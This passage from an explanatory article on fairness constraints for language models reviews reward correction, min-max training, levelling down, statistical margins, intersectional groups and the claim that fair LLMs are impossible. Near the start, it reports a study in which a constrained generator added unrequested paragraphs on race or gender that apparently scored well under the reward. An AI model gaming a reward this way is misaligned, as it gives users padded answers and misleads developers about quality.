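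Three language models then judged whether the substance and tone of each answer would stay the same for the other group. Both methods did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the constraint on the generator did best. Correcting the scorer reduced stereotypes, but the generator added paragraphs of unrequested commentary on race or gender, perhaps because such passages scored well under both prompts. The judges' agreement was only fair after correcting for chance, so small differences in their scores mean little.

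A developer could combine the methods by using the averaged reward as the quality score in a constraint on the generator, which would cancel the constant preference of 0.24 points. This requires matched prompts, and Demir and colleagues did not try it.

When groups ask different questions, the developer needs another way to put their scores on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows annotators to compare answers to different prompts. Comparing an answer to one group's question with an answer to another's would help determine the constants that ordinary preference data does not, although people may find such comparisons hard.

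The developer can also have people rate a sample of answers, then subtract the reward model's average error for each group from its scores. If the errors on individual answers have a standard deviation of one point, then with 400 rated answers per group, the estimated difference between two groups' average errors would have a standard error of 0.07 points. The developer would have to repeat this during training, because the errors change with the answers. Mire and colleagues note that the people who label preference data often don't represent a model's users. If the raters themselves undervalue answers to one group, the correction will build their bias into the constraint.

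## Equalising groups or improving the worst-served group

Even with a perfectly accurate quality score, a developer can make two groups equal by serving one of them worse, which philosophers call levelling down. In the 80/60 example, the closest model that satisfied the first-moment constraint brought both groups to about 71%. Group A lost nine points, though group B could have improved without that loss.

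### Why levelling down happens

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. It misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can relabel some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, the developer could close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but the system would then miss more cancers among white patients.

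An equality constraint leaves the common level open, so the rest of the objective determines it. For a classifier, that is usually overall accuracy. Changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions, so the way to equalise the groups with the smallest loss of accuracy is usually to raise one group's level and lower the other's. KL divergence had the same effect in the 80/60 example.

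Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on census data with three fairness criteria. Each time, the software raised the relevant rate for the worse-off sex and lowered it for the other. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap but lowered average detection rates in every group.

A penalty on the gap between groups can explicitly push a model to do worse for the best-served group. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) penalises the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. The gradient of this penalty lowers the probability of a correct diagnosis for patients in the best-served group, just as the penalty on the quality gap made unacceptable answers to group A more likely.

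Reporting only the gap between groups hides such losses. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compared models that write chest X-ray reports and found that several general-purpose and medical models had small gaps between demographic groups but wrote much worse reports overall. The paper's own fine-tuning method reduced the gaps and kept quality close to the best model's, so greater equality does not always require a large loss of quality.

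### What each rule would choose

Suppose the two groups send the same number of prompts, and further training could turn the 80/60 assistant into any of four generators. The percentages are shares of acceptable answers.

| Group A | Group B | Average | Gap in points | Rule that picks this generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 62% | 75.0% | 26 | Highest average |
| 82% | 67% | 74.5% | 15 | Highest average with at least 65% for each group |
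| 76% | 71% | 73.5% | 5 | Highest quality for the worst-served group |
| 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 0 | Exact equality |

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend rules like the 65% minimum, which they call "minimum rate constraints". Capping each group's error rate at 35% would be the same rule. Min-max training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it would pick the 76/71 generator if the loss were the error rate.

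Requiring exact equality leads to choosing the only generator that is worse for both groups than the 76/71 one. With a tolerance of five points, the 76/71 generator would satisfy the constraint and be chosen for its higher average. Much of the harm in this example therefore comes from requiring a gap of exactly zero.

A weakness of min-max training is that it ignores group size. If group A sent 90% of the prompts, choosing the 76/71 generator over the 88/62 one would make group A lose twelve acceptable answers for every one that group B gained. Setting a minimum instead lets the developer limit this loss. Lowering the minimum from 71% to 67% would allow the 82/67 generator, which would raise the overall average from 75.5% to 80.5%.

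### Why min-max is never worse than equality

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that, within any set of models, every group does at least as well under the min-max model as under a model that gives all groups the same loss. The min-max model minimises the highest group loss, so if another model in the set gives every group a loss of g, no group's loss under the min-max model can exceed g.

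One could therefore find an equal model by finding the min-max model and then deliberately adding errors for every group that does better than the worst-served one. In experiments, Diana and colleagues found cases where min-max training did markedly better than equalising errors, both for models that predict numbers and for models that predict categories.

The argument covers only the comparison between min-max and exactly equal models. The best-served group can still do worse under min-max than under ordinary training, as group A does when it falls from 88% to 76%.

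To find a min-max model, Diana and colleagues give each group a weight and train a model to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' losses. They then multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size, and train again, so that groups with high losses count for more in the next round. The result is a random choice among the models from all rounds. With K groups, ln K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest loss within ε of the best possible value. For an ε of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds with two groups and 19,400 with 48. Each round requires training a model to the optimum, so nobody could run this exact procedure on a large language model.

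A second version minimises the overall loss while capping every group's loss, using non-negative multipliers. If several models have the same highest group loss, this version favours the one with the lowest average loss. Both versions allow overlapping groups and need group labels only during training, which suits chatbots because they rarely have this information about their users.

### Min-max with human preferences

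*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the rule to language models trained on human preferences. It gives each group its own reward model r_u and looks for the generator that maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(new generator ‖ original generator).

The groups here are people with different tastes, so the same answer can be good for one group and poor for another. This makes the groups hard to compare. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so one group's rewards could be so high that its average is never the lowest. Training would then give that group no weight, however badly the model served it.

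Rewarding the lowest score directly may also be a poor way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) measures how well a model's answers match the views of different groups. In some of its tests, training on the lowest group score made the groups fairly equal, but the worst-served group scored lower than it did under a method that adjusts the groups' weights during training. One possible reason is that the lowest score reflects only one group at a time, so the model learns nothing from the others.

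A developer can apply the same rule without any training. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) chooses among existing system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a user's message, to improve the information that the worst-served groups receive. Its groups include users whose questions suggest low health or financial literacy. This approach takes far less computation than fine-tuning, but it can improve quality only as much as the available prompts allow.

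### When one group's gain is another's loss

Min-max and equality lead to the same result when a developer can always help the worst-served group by taking something from the others. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) tested such a case, though not with a language model. A program moved around a small network whose nodes belonged to three groups, and each step earned a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for that node's group.

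The program earns the most total reward by going to a node worth 0.3 and staying there, but this leaves the other two groups with almost nothing. Eaton and colleagues required every group to receive an average of at least 0.04 per step, and all three groups reached this minimum after a few rounds of training. As the researchers raised the minimum, the groups' rewards moved closer together until they were equal, and the total reward fell.

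If we ignore the time spent moving between nodes, a minimum of 0.04 per group requires the program to spend 40% of its time on the group with the lowest reward and 20% on the middle one. The total reward then falls from 0.30 to an estimated 0.20 per step. Full equality gives each group about 0.055, for a total of 0.16.

In this task, a step spent on one group is lost to the others. With a language model, a good answer to one user does not use up anything another user needs. The groups do share the model's parameters and training budget, so improving answers for one can still leave another worse off, but the trade-off is not necessarily as steep as the one in the network.

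### The case for equality

A minimum can leave a large gap between groups. The 82/67 generator meets the 65% minimum even though group B gets almost twice as many unacceptable answers as group A. A 100/65 generator would also meet it.

How much a quality gap between groups matters depends on what people use the answers for. If an assistant explains symptoms, group B is no worse off when group A's explanations improve. If it writes job applications, improving the letters for group A alone can make members of group B less likely to get a job. Requiring equal quality guards against this harm, whereas requiring only a minimum quality for each group does not.

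Some duties also concern equal treatment itself. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a dispute over social security benefits for spouses, the US Supreme Court held that the injury was the stigma of unequal treatment. On that view, either extending a benefit to the disfavoured sex or withdrawing it from the favoured one can be a remedy. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that equal treatment can still express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971.

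They accept levelling down in a few situations. One is when an entrenched advantage uses up a limited resource, such as men's college sports taking most of the budget. Another is as a temporary form of protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a developer could withhold a new feature from everyone until it works for speakers of every dialect, which would create pressure to fix it. Permanently giving one group worse answers would be much harder to defend, since it would create no such pressure.

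### Right proportions with unequal quality

In *Equalized Generative Treatment* (ICML, 2026), Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec study these questions in models that generate images and text. The groups are the people shown or described in the outputs, not the users. The paper defines quality as how closely a model's outputs about a group resemble real images or text about that group.

They measure resemblance with an f-divergence. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of output y among real examples and under the model, then

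D_f(P‖Q) = E[f(p(y)/q(y))],

where the average is over the model's outputs and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. This form assumes that the model can produce every real example. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence.

Suppose the model mentions each group as often as the real examples do. The overall divergence is then the average of the groups' divergences, weighted by the groups' shares:

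D_f(P‖Q) = Σ π_a D_f(P_a‖Q_a).

Here π_a is group a's share, and P_a and Q_a are the real and generated outputs about that group. The overall divergence is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. With two equally common groups and an overall divergence of ε, one group can be at ε + γ/2 and the other at ε − γ/2. Vérine and colleagues use this construction to prove that for any γ below ε, some model has the right proportions and an overall divergence of ε, but its divergence for one group is at least γ higher than for every other group. In one example with bell curves, two groups had divergences of 0.02 and 1.98, although the overall divergence was 1.

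The theorem as stated is slightly too broad, because some divergences have a maximum that ε + γ/2 may exceed. The formula also implies that a group's divergence can't exceed the overall divergence divided by the group's share of the outputs. The result is therefore most worrying for small groups. A group with a tenth of the outputs can have up to ten times the overall divergence, compared with at most twice for a group with half.

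### Equal treatment measured by divergence

Vérine and colleagues define equalized generative treatment as the requirement that

|D_f(P_a‖Q_a) − D_f(P_b‖Q_b)| ≤ δ for every pair of groups a and b.

This definition resembles a first-moment constraint with tolerance δ, but it compares whole distributions with real examples instead of averaging a score, so it detects a lack of variety that an average score can miss. But it doesn't detect flaws in the real examples. If Wikipedia's biographies of women contained less information than those of men, a model that imitated both perfectly would satisfy the definition and still write worse biographies of women.

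Their second theorem gives the price of this requirement. For a model with the right proportions,

D_f(P‖Q) ≥ max over groups of D_f(P_a‖Q*_a) − δ,

where Q*_a is the best the model family could do for group a if it could treat each group separately. The reason is simple. The hardest group can't go below its own best value, and every other group must stay within δ of it.

For example, suppose the lowest possible divergence is 0.1 for biographies of men, which make up 75% of the total, and 0.3 for biographies of women. A model that reached both would have an overall divergence of 0.15. Exact equality would require a divergence of at least 0.3 for both groups, so the biographies of men would be at least three times as far from real ones, and those of women would not improve.

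Vérine and colleagues argue from the theorem for min-max training, since any model that serves all groups equally well is limited by its hardest group. But in this example, 0.1 and 0.3 would satisfy the min-max rule, because nothing can lower the 0.3. Min-max training promotes equal treatment only while the worst-served group can still improve.

They considered directly penalising the differences between the groups' divergences but rejected this as impractical. Developers usually can't compute an f-divergence and have to work with a bound on it. A gap penalty has to push some divergences down and others up at the same time, which requires an upper bound for the former and a lower bound for the latter. This objection does not apply to a quality score, because developers can estimate its average and move it in either direction.

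### The min-max algorithm

Each training step samples a batch of real examples and computes the average loss for each group. A single batch may contain few examples of a group, so the algorithm keeps a running average:

L_a ← αL_a + (1 − α)ℓ_a,

where ℓ_a is group a's loss in the current batch. In the image experiments α was 0.9, so the running average mostly reflected the last ten batches or so. The algorithm then picks the group with the highest running average and updates the model to lower that group's loss in the current batch. This takes one model and one training run, unlike the thousands of rounds in the theory above.

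The image models were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. One group may have the higher loss at low noise and the other at high noise, so the algorithm picks the worst-served group separately at each noise level.

Vérine and colleagues compared min-max with two alternatives. Conditional training tells the model which group to generate. Reweighting multiplies each group's loss by a weight that favours under-represented groups.

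### Results for images

The images were faces, 44% of them male. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, so it mainly measures quality. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, so it measures variety. The combined gap is the difference between men and women in precision plus recall. VP and VE are two versions of the same kind of diffusion model, and the images generated by each had the same proportions of men and women as the real ones.

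| Model | Training | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP | Original | 95.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 2.2 |
| VP | Min-max | 96.8 | 96.7 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 0.3 |
| VE | Original | 95.9 | 98.0 | 87.8 | 83.4 | 2.3 |
| VE | Min-max | 96.9 | 97.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 | 0.8 |

The VP model's scores for men and women became almost perfectly equal, but recall for men fell by five points. Vérine and colleagues describe such changes as a redistribution of errors between groups. This result is worse than a redistribution, because the table shows that women also lost a little on both measures. Min-max training therefore closed the gap without improving the outputs for women, who had the lower total at the start.

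With the VE model, recall improved for both sexes, but more for women, which is how min-max training should work. Both models got worse for both sexes on the Fréchet Inception Distance, another common measure of image quality.

### Results for biographies

For text, Vérine and colleagues fine-tuned four small language models to write Wikipedia-style biographies. About three quarters of the real biographies were about men. The gaps between groups were much larger than for images. Before min-max training, the three-billion-parameter Llama model had 53% precision for biographies of men and 78% for women, but 87% recall for men and 72% for women. Which group is worse served therefore depends on whether quality (precision) or variety (recall) matters more.

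The table gives the sum of the precision gap and the recall gap.

| Model | Original | Conditional | Reweighted | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.7 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.4 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 33.0 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 28.8 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 27.9 |

These figures are not comparable with the combined gap for images, because in that gap a lead in precision could cancel a deficit in recall. Calculated that way, the gap for the larger Llama model would have fallen from 10.3 to 9.4 points, rather than from 40.4 to 35.1.

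Min-max training reduced the gap in all four models, but only by 3% to 16%. Conditional training reduced it slightly more in the smaller Llama model, as did reweighting in the instruction-tuned Gemma model. According to the conference summary of *Equalized Generative Treatment*, min-max training reduces hidden gaps more reliably than existing methods. It was more reliable than conditional training, which made both Gemma models less equal. Its advantage over reweighting is less clear, because reweighting also narrowed the combined gap for every text and image model, though usually by less.

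The better-served group lost more in some models than in others. In the larger Llama model, precision rose by 1.7 points for men and fell by 1.4 for women. In the pretrained Gemma model, precision rose by about 1.8 points for men, and no other figure fell by more than 0.01. The gap could therefore narrow somewhat with hardly any levelling down, although most of it remained.

### Equal losses and unequal outputs

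The most important finding for a developer is Vérine and colleagues' conclusion that equal training losses are a useful diagnostic but do not ensure equal outputs. In the VP image model, all three methods brought the losses for men and women closer together, and conditional training almost eliminated the difference. But conditional training also widened the recall gap from 4.2 to 6.8 points and the combined gap from 2.2 to 5.2.

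For text, part of the reason may be that some writing is harder to predict, even for a perfect model. Next-token loss is the sum of an unavoidable part, which reflects this difficulty, and the model's KL divergence from the real texts. Suppose the loss per token is 2.5 for biographies of men and 2.4 for biographies of women, and the unavoidable parts are 2.3 and 2.1. The divergences are then 0.2 and 0.3, so the model imitates biographies of women less well, but min-max training would focus on biographies of men because their loss is higher. If it lowered that loss to 2.4 and left the other unchanged, the divergences would be 0.1 and 0.3, and the gap between them would double.

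A developer could reduce this problem by subtracting the loss of a strong reference model on the same texts, which would remove much of the unavoidable part of the loss. The developer could instead apply the min-max rule to quality scores of sampled answers, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does with rewards. This takes more work, but it compares the groups on the answers they receive.

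## Whether equality in training holds in use

A developer closes the quality gap on a particular sample of prompts, with particular group labels and sampling settings. If any of these differ in use, the gap can reopen even though the model's parameters stay the same.

### How the smallest group limits certainty

The noise in single training batches largely averages out over many steps, but the error from having a limited set of prompts does not. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

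P(|measured average − true average| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²),

where n is the number of prompts drawn at random from a group, with one answer each. *FAST-CAD* (2025), which proposes a fairer way to diagnose strokes, applies this inequality to each demographic group to bound the gap between groups.

A developer needs about 3,500 prompts per group to know both groups' averages to within 2.5 points with 95% confidence. At that precision, a measured gap of zero means the true gap is at most five points. With 48 groups, the developer needs only about 6,000 prompts per group, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

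The size of the smallest group matters much more. If a group sends 1% of all prompts, a random sample needs about 350,000 prompts to include 3,500 from that group. With 200 prompts from the group, the inequality leaves its average uncertain by about ten points, and extra prompts from other groups don't reduce that uncertainty.

These figures apply only to prompts that the model did not train on. Training fits the model to the training prompts, so the gap measured on them tends to be smaller than the gap on new prompts. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this "fairness overfitting". They trained classifiers on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, with and without three kinds of fairness penalty. In every case the gap between men and women was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training examples.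 With some penalties, the increase was twice as large as in ordinary training.

Their bound on the difference depends on how much information the trained model contains about its training examples. It is also proportional to 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. With 1,000 examples, a 900/100 split makes this factor 2.7 times as large as an even split. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that equality carries over to the population if the information grows more slowly than the number of examples and no group's share shrinks towards zero. A large language model can memorise a great deal, so testing on new prompts is a safer check than such a bound.

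### Leaving a margin

Suppose the developer lets output quality for group A exceed that for group B by up to five points. Training will usually stop at that limit, because closing the gap further would raise the loss. The gap on the training data is then five points, and the true gap is about as likely to be above five as below. Although a larger sample makes violations of such a limit smaller, Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that the chance of a violation approaches one half as the sample grows.

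Their remedy is to leave a margin:

measured lead + z × standard error ≤ tolerance.

The developer chooses z to set the probability that the limit holds in the population. For 95%, z is 1.645. If both groups get acceptable answers about 71% of the time, a tolerance of five points works out as follows:

| Prompts from A | Prompts from B | Margin in points | Largest measured lead allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
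| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 5.3 | None |

In the last row, the margin exceeds the tolerance, so group A would have to be slightly behind group B to meet the limit. A matching limit on B's lead would require the reverse. No model can meet both, so 200 prompts are too few to certify a five-point tolerance by this method.

Adding the margin directly makes the optimisation harder. Xue and colleagues instead require the limit to hold under every slight reweighting of the training examples, including the one that makes the gap largest. If they allow reweightings up to size z²/n, measured by the χ² divergence, the worst case exceeds the ordinary average by almost exactly the margin. A multiplier then enforces this stricter limit.

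In a test on census data, the method limited the difference between how often a classifier predicted a high income for men and for women. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary constraint held on new data about half the time. With margins meant to make it hold 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% of the time, it held about as often as intended. The 95% margin raised the error rate by about two percentage points compared with the ordinary constraint.

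The method needs a tolerance because exact equality allows no margin. The proof also assumes a single best model, but a neural network has many equivalent ones.

For language models, a separate test is more practical. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) divide the prompts into two sets. They use the first set to train the model to be helpful while keeping its average harmfulness, plus a margin, below a limit. They then use the second set to calculate an upper confidence bound on harmfulness. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

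This test was tried on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The constraint was on harmfulness, as scored by another model, rather than on a gap between groups, but the same test would work for a quality gap if the constraint set a tolerance for it. The guarantee covers only a single attempt. If a developer tests ten unacceptable models, each on fresh prompts and with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

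### Overlapping groups

Equality by sex and equality by ethnicity do not guarantee equality for their combinations. Suppose four equally large groups get these shares of acceptable answers:

| | Ethnic group 1 | Ethnic group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Men | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Both first-moment constraints hold exactly, yet women in the second ethnic group are 20 points behind women in the first.

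Constraining the four combinations directly solves this, and it also makes the averages by sex and by ethnicity equal. But each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Adding a yes-or-no attribute, such as disability, to the earlier example would double its 48 combined groups to 96. A sample of 10,000 prompts would then contain only about 100 per group, even if all groups were equally common.

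Several limits are also less likely to hold together than any one alone. If 47 independent limits each hold with 95% probability, the probability that they all hold is only 9%. Raising that to 95% requires making each margin almost twice as large.

In *Fair Risk Control*, Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024) correct a model for many overlapping groups after training. For a language model, they compare how likely certain words are for each group of prompts. They might require, for example, that words for male-stereotyped jobs be equally likely after prompts about women and prompts about men.

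The algorithm looks for a group and word list whose difference from the overall average is too large. It shifts the probabilities of those words for that group's prompts, adjusts them so they are valid probabilities again, and repeats. Correcting one group can disturb another, but every correction lowers the same overall measure of disparity by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. The number of prompts needed in each round grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

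So little data is enough partly because the method multiplies each group's difference from the average by its share of the prompts, which gives the smallest groups the least protection. With a threshold of 0.002, a group that sends half the prompts can differ by 0.4 percentage points, but one that sends 1% can differ by 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. After correction, the weighted differences between male and female prompts were below 0.002 for six kinds of words, and the model's general prediction loss hardly changed. This experiment used only two groups, which did not overlap.

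Output quality is harder to correct this way because it depends on the whole answer. A developer could sample several answers, score them and choose one using a tilt for each of the user's groups. But this requires group information every time the system answers, whereas a training constraint requires it only during training.

### Missing group labels

Chatbot developers often lack group labels even for training, so one option is to guess the group from the prompt. Suppose the guesses are wrong for a random 20% of people in each of two equally large groups. In the 80/60 example, people labelled A get acceptable answers 76% of the time and people labelled B 64%, so the gap looks like 12 points instead of 20. A constraint that allows a five-point gap between the guessed groups would therefore allow a true gap of more than eight points.

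Random errors can only hide part of a gap, so equalising the guessed groups exactly would still equalise the real ones. Errors that depend on how people write are more harmful. Suppose a classifier recognises members of group B only if they write in dialect, which half of them do, and puts everyone else in A. Training could bring both guessed groups to 75% while A's true average is 77.5% and B's is 72.5%. This happens if B's dialect writers are at 75% and its other members are at 70%.

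In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose VFair, a method that needs no group labels. If every example had the same loss, every group would have the same average loss, however people were divided. VFair therefore minimises the standard deviation of the losses while trying to keep their average as low as in ordinary training.

For a group that makes up a share p of the examples, the gap between its average loss and everyone else's is at most

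standard deviation / √(p(1 − p)).

This is twice the standard deviation for a group with half the examples, but ten times for a group with 1%.

In each training step, VFair gives an example a weight of λ + (its loss − average loss)/(standard deviation of the losses), so examples with high losses count for more. It sets λ high enough that lowering the variation in loss does not work against lowering the average loss.

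VFair worked best for predicting numbers. On COMPAS, treated as a task of predicting a number between 0 and 1, it cut the largest gap between groups from 0.025 to 0.009, while the average squared error rose only from 0.231 to 0.232. On data about law students, the gap fell by about a tenth. Another method nearly eliminated the gap on COMPAS, but its error was 0.250, the same as predicting 0.5 for everyone.

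VFair did little for accuracy in classification, and a yes-or-no quality score would suit it no better. If 70% of answers are acceptable, the variance of the score is 0.7 × 0.3 whichever users get the bad answers, so a developer can't lower the variance without changing the average. The variance of next-token losses is less tied to their average, but much of it comes from some texts being harder to predict. Wang and colleagues did not test text generation.

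*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) instead trains a classifier to sort people into groups and gives each group its own model. It aims for every group to do better with its own model than with a shared one or another group's. These groups need not correspond to sex or ethnicity, and the method's guarantee still assumes a minimum group size.

### New prompts and new settings

A gap can also reopen when users start asking different questions. Suppose group A gets acceptable answers to 80% of its programming questions and 60% of its health questions, and group B gets the reverse. If each group splits its questions evenly between the two topics, both average 70%. If programming grows to 80% of everyone's questions, A's average rises to 76% and B's falls to 64%. Applying the constraint to each topic separately prevents this, but it doesn't cover topics absent from training.

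Changing how a system samples its answers can also make the groups unequal. Most language models have a temperature setting, and lowering it makes likely outputs even more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses between one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to each prompt. Every prompt from A has a 70% chance of success, while half of B's have a 95% chance and half have 45%, so both groups average 70%. Halving the temperature squares the odds of success on each prompt, which raises A's average to 84% and leaves B's at 70%.

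*Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in diffusion language models, which start with a block of blank positions and fill in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. Users can speed these models up by filling more positions per step, and can also change the block length and the rule for which positions to fill first.

The researchers measured stereotyping rather than output quality. They asked questions about two people, such as whether the older or the younger one is forgetful, without giving enough information to answer. The score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype, so 0 means the two kinds of answer are equally common.

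At the default settings, fine-tuning lowered the score of one model, LLaDA-8B, from 0.12 to 0.015. When the same fine-tuned model used blocks of eight positions and filled eight positions per step, it scored 0.169, higher than the original model's 0.130 at those settings.

However, 41% of the fine-tuned model's answers at those settings were in an unusable format and were left out of the score. Across the settings where fewer than 10% of answers were unusable, the model's score ranged from 0.006 to 0.035. The improvement therefore mostly held at settings where the model worked properly, although the remaining bias still more than doubled from its level at the default settings.

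Saito and colleagues also tried penalising differences between the probabilities of words such as "man" and "woman". At the fastest setting with short blocks, one such penalty lowered LLaDA-8B's score to 0.037, with fewer than 1% of answers unusable. In the related LLaDA-1.5, the same penalty raised the score at that setting from 0.058 to 0.103. A training method that makes one model robust may therefore not work for another.

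### The argument that fair language models are impossible

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no general-purpose language model can satisfy the usual fairness criteria across all its uses. Two of their arguments have little bearing on equal output quality. One is that developers can't remove all traces of sex or ethnicity from training text, since models can often infer them from how people write. But a quality constraint compares groups and does not require hiding group membership from the model. The other is that chatbots can use information from websites without sending them visitors, which may be unfair to the people who run the websites but is a separate question from whether users get equally good answers.

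Their argument about context is more relevant. A general-purpose model serves many populations for many purposes, and each may require a different kind of fairness. They cite a theorem by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might serve. The programming and health example shows the same problem for equal quality. If output quality differs between the groups on any topic, some mix of questions will produce an overall gap.

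This conclusion is weaker if small gaps between groups are allowed. If every group gets acceptable answers at least 95% of the time on every topic, no mix of questions can produce a gap of more than five percentage points. A very capable model could therefore, in principle, keep gaps small across all uses. This argument doesn't apply to tasks where models still often fail, or to measures of quality with no upper limit.

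Anthis and colleagues also point out that different uses can have conflicting requirements. A lender may have to ignore a person's sex, while a doctor may need to know it. This is a serious problem for methods that remove information about sex from the model. It is less serious for training for equal quality, because the quality score can reward using that information in medicine and penalise using it in lending, provided someone defines good answers for each use.

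Finally, they argue that combining fair components does not guarantee a fair system. Suppose a translation program succeeds on 90% of requests from each of two groups, A and B, and an assistant succeeds on 80% from each. If all the translation failures for A fall on requests where the assistant would fail anyway, the combined system succeeds 80% of the time for A. If the failures never overlap for B, it succeeds only 70% of the time for B. The developer has to test the whole system, because testing each component separately would show no gap between the groups.

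The practical obstacle is the number of cases. With 48 groups, 20 tasks and five sampling settings, there are 4,800 averages. Measuring all of them to within 2.5 points, with 95% confidence overall, would take about 47 million scored answers under Hoeffding's inequality. An automatic scorer could score that many answers at considerable cost, but its biases would affect every result.

The title is therefore stronger than the arguments support. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and they leave open how close a model could come to satisfying the criteria. But they make a strong case that no one can currently certify a general-purpose model as fair for everything it might do.

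### Auditing a defined task

A developer can still state and test a constraint for one task. For example, when the model answers adult users' questions about symptoms in one country at the default settings, the share of answers doctors find acceptable could be required to differ by at most five points between men and women. If the true share is 71% for both groups, the model would have an 80% chance of passing a test with 95% confidence using about 1,400 rated answers per group, which is a realistic number for doctors to rate.

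Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations tied to specific contexts, so this reply is largely compatible with their position. They also suggest using AI to simulate users and judge answers, but warn that this could reproduce the biases it is meant to detect.

Such an audit applies only to the task, groups and settings it covers, and the developer has to repeat it when the model or its users' questions change. It also requires a representative sample of real prompts, which outside researchers rarely have. Anthis and colleagues therefore want companies to share information about how people use their models and how the models respond.
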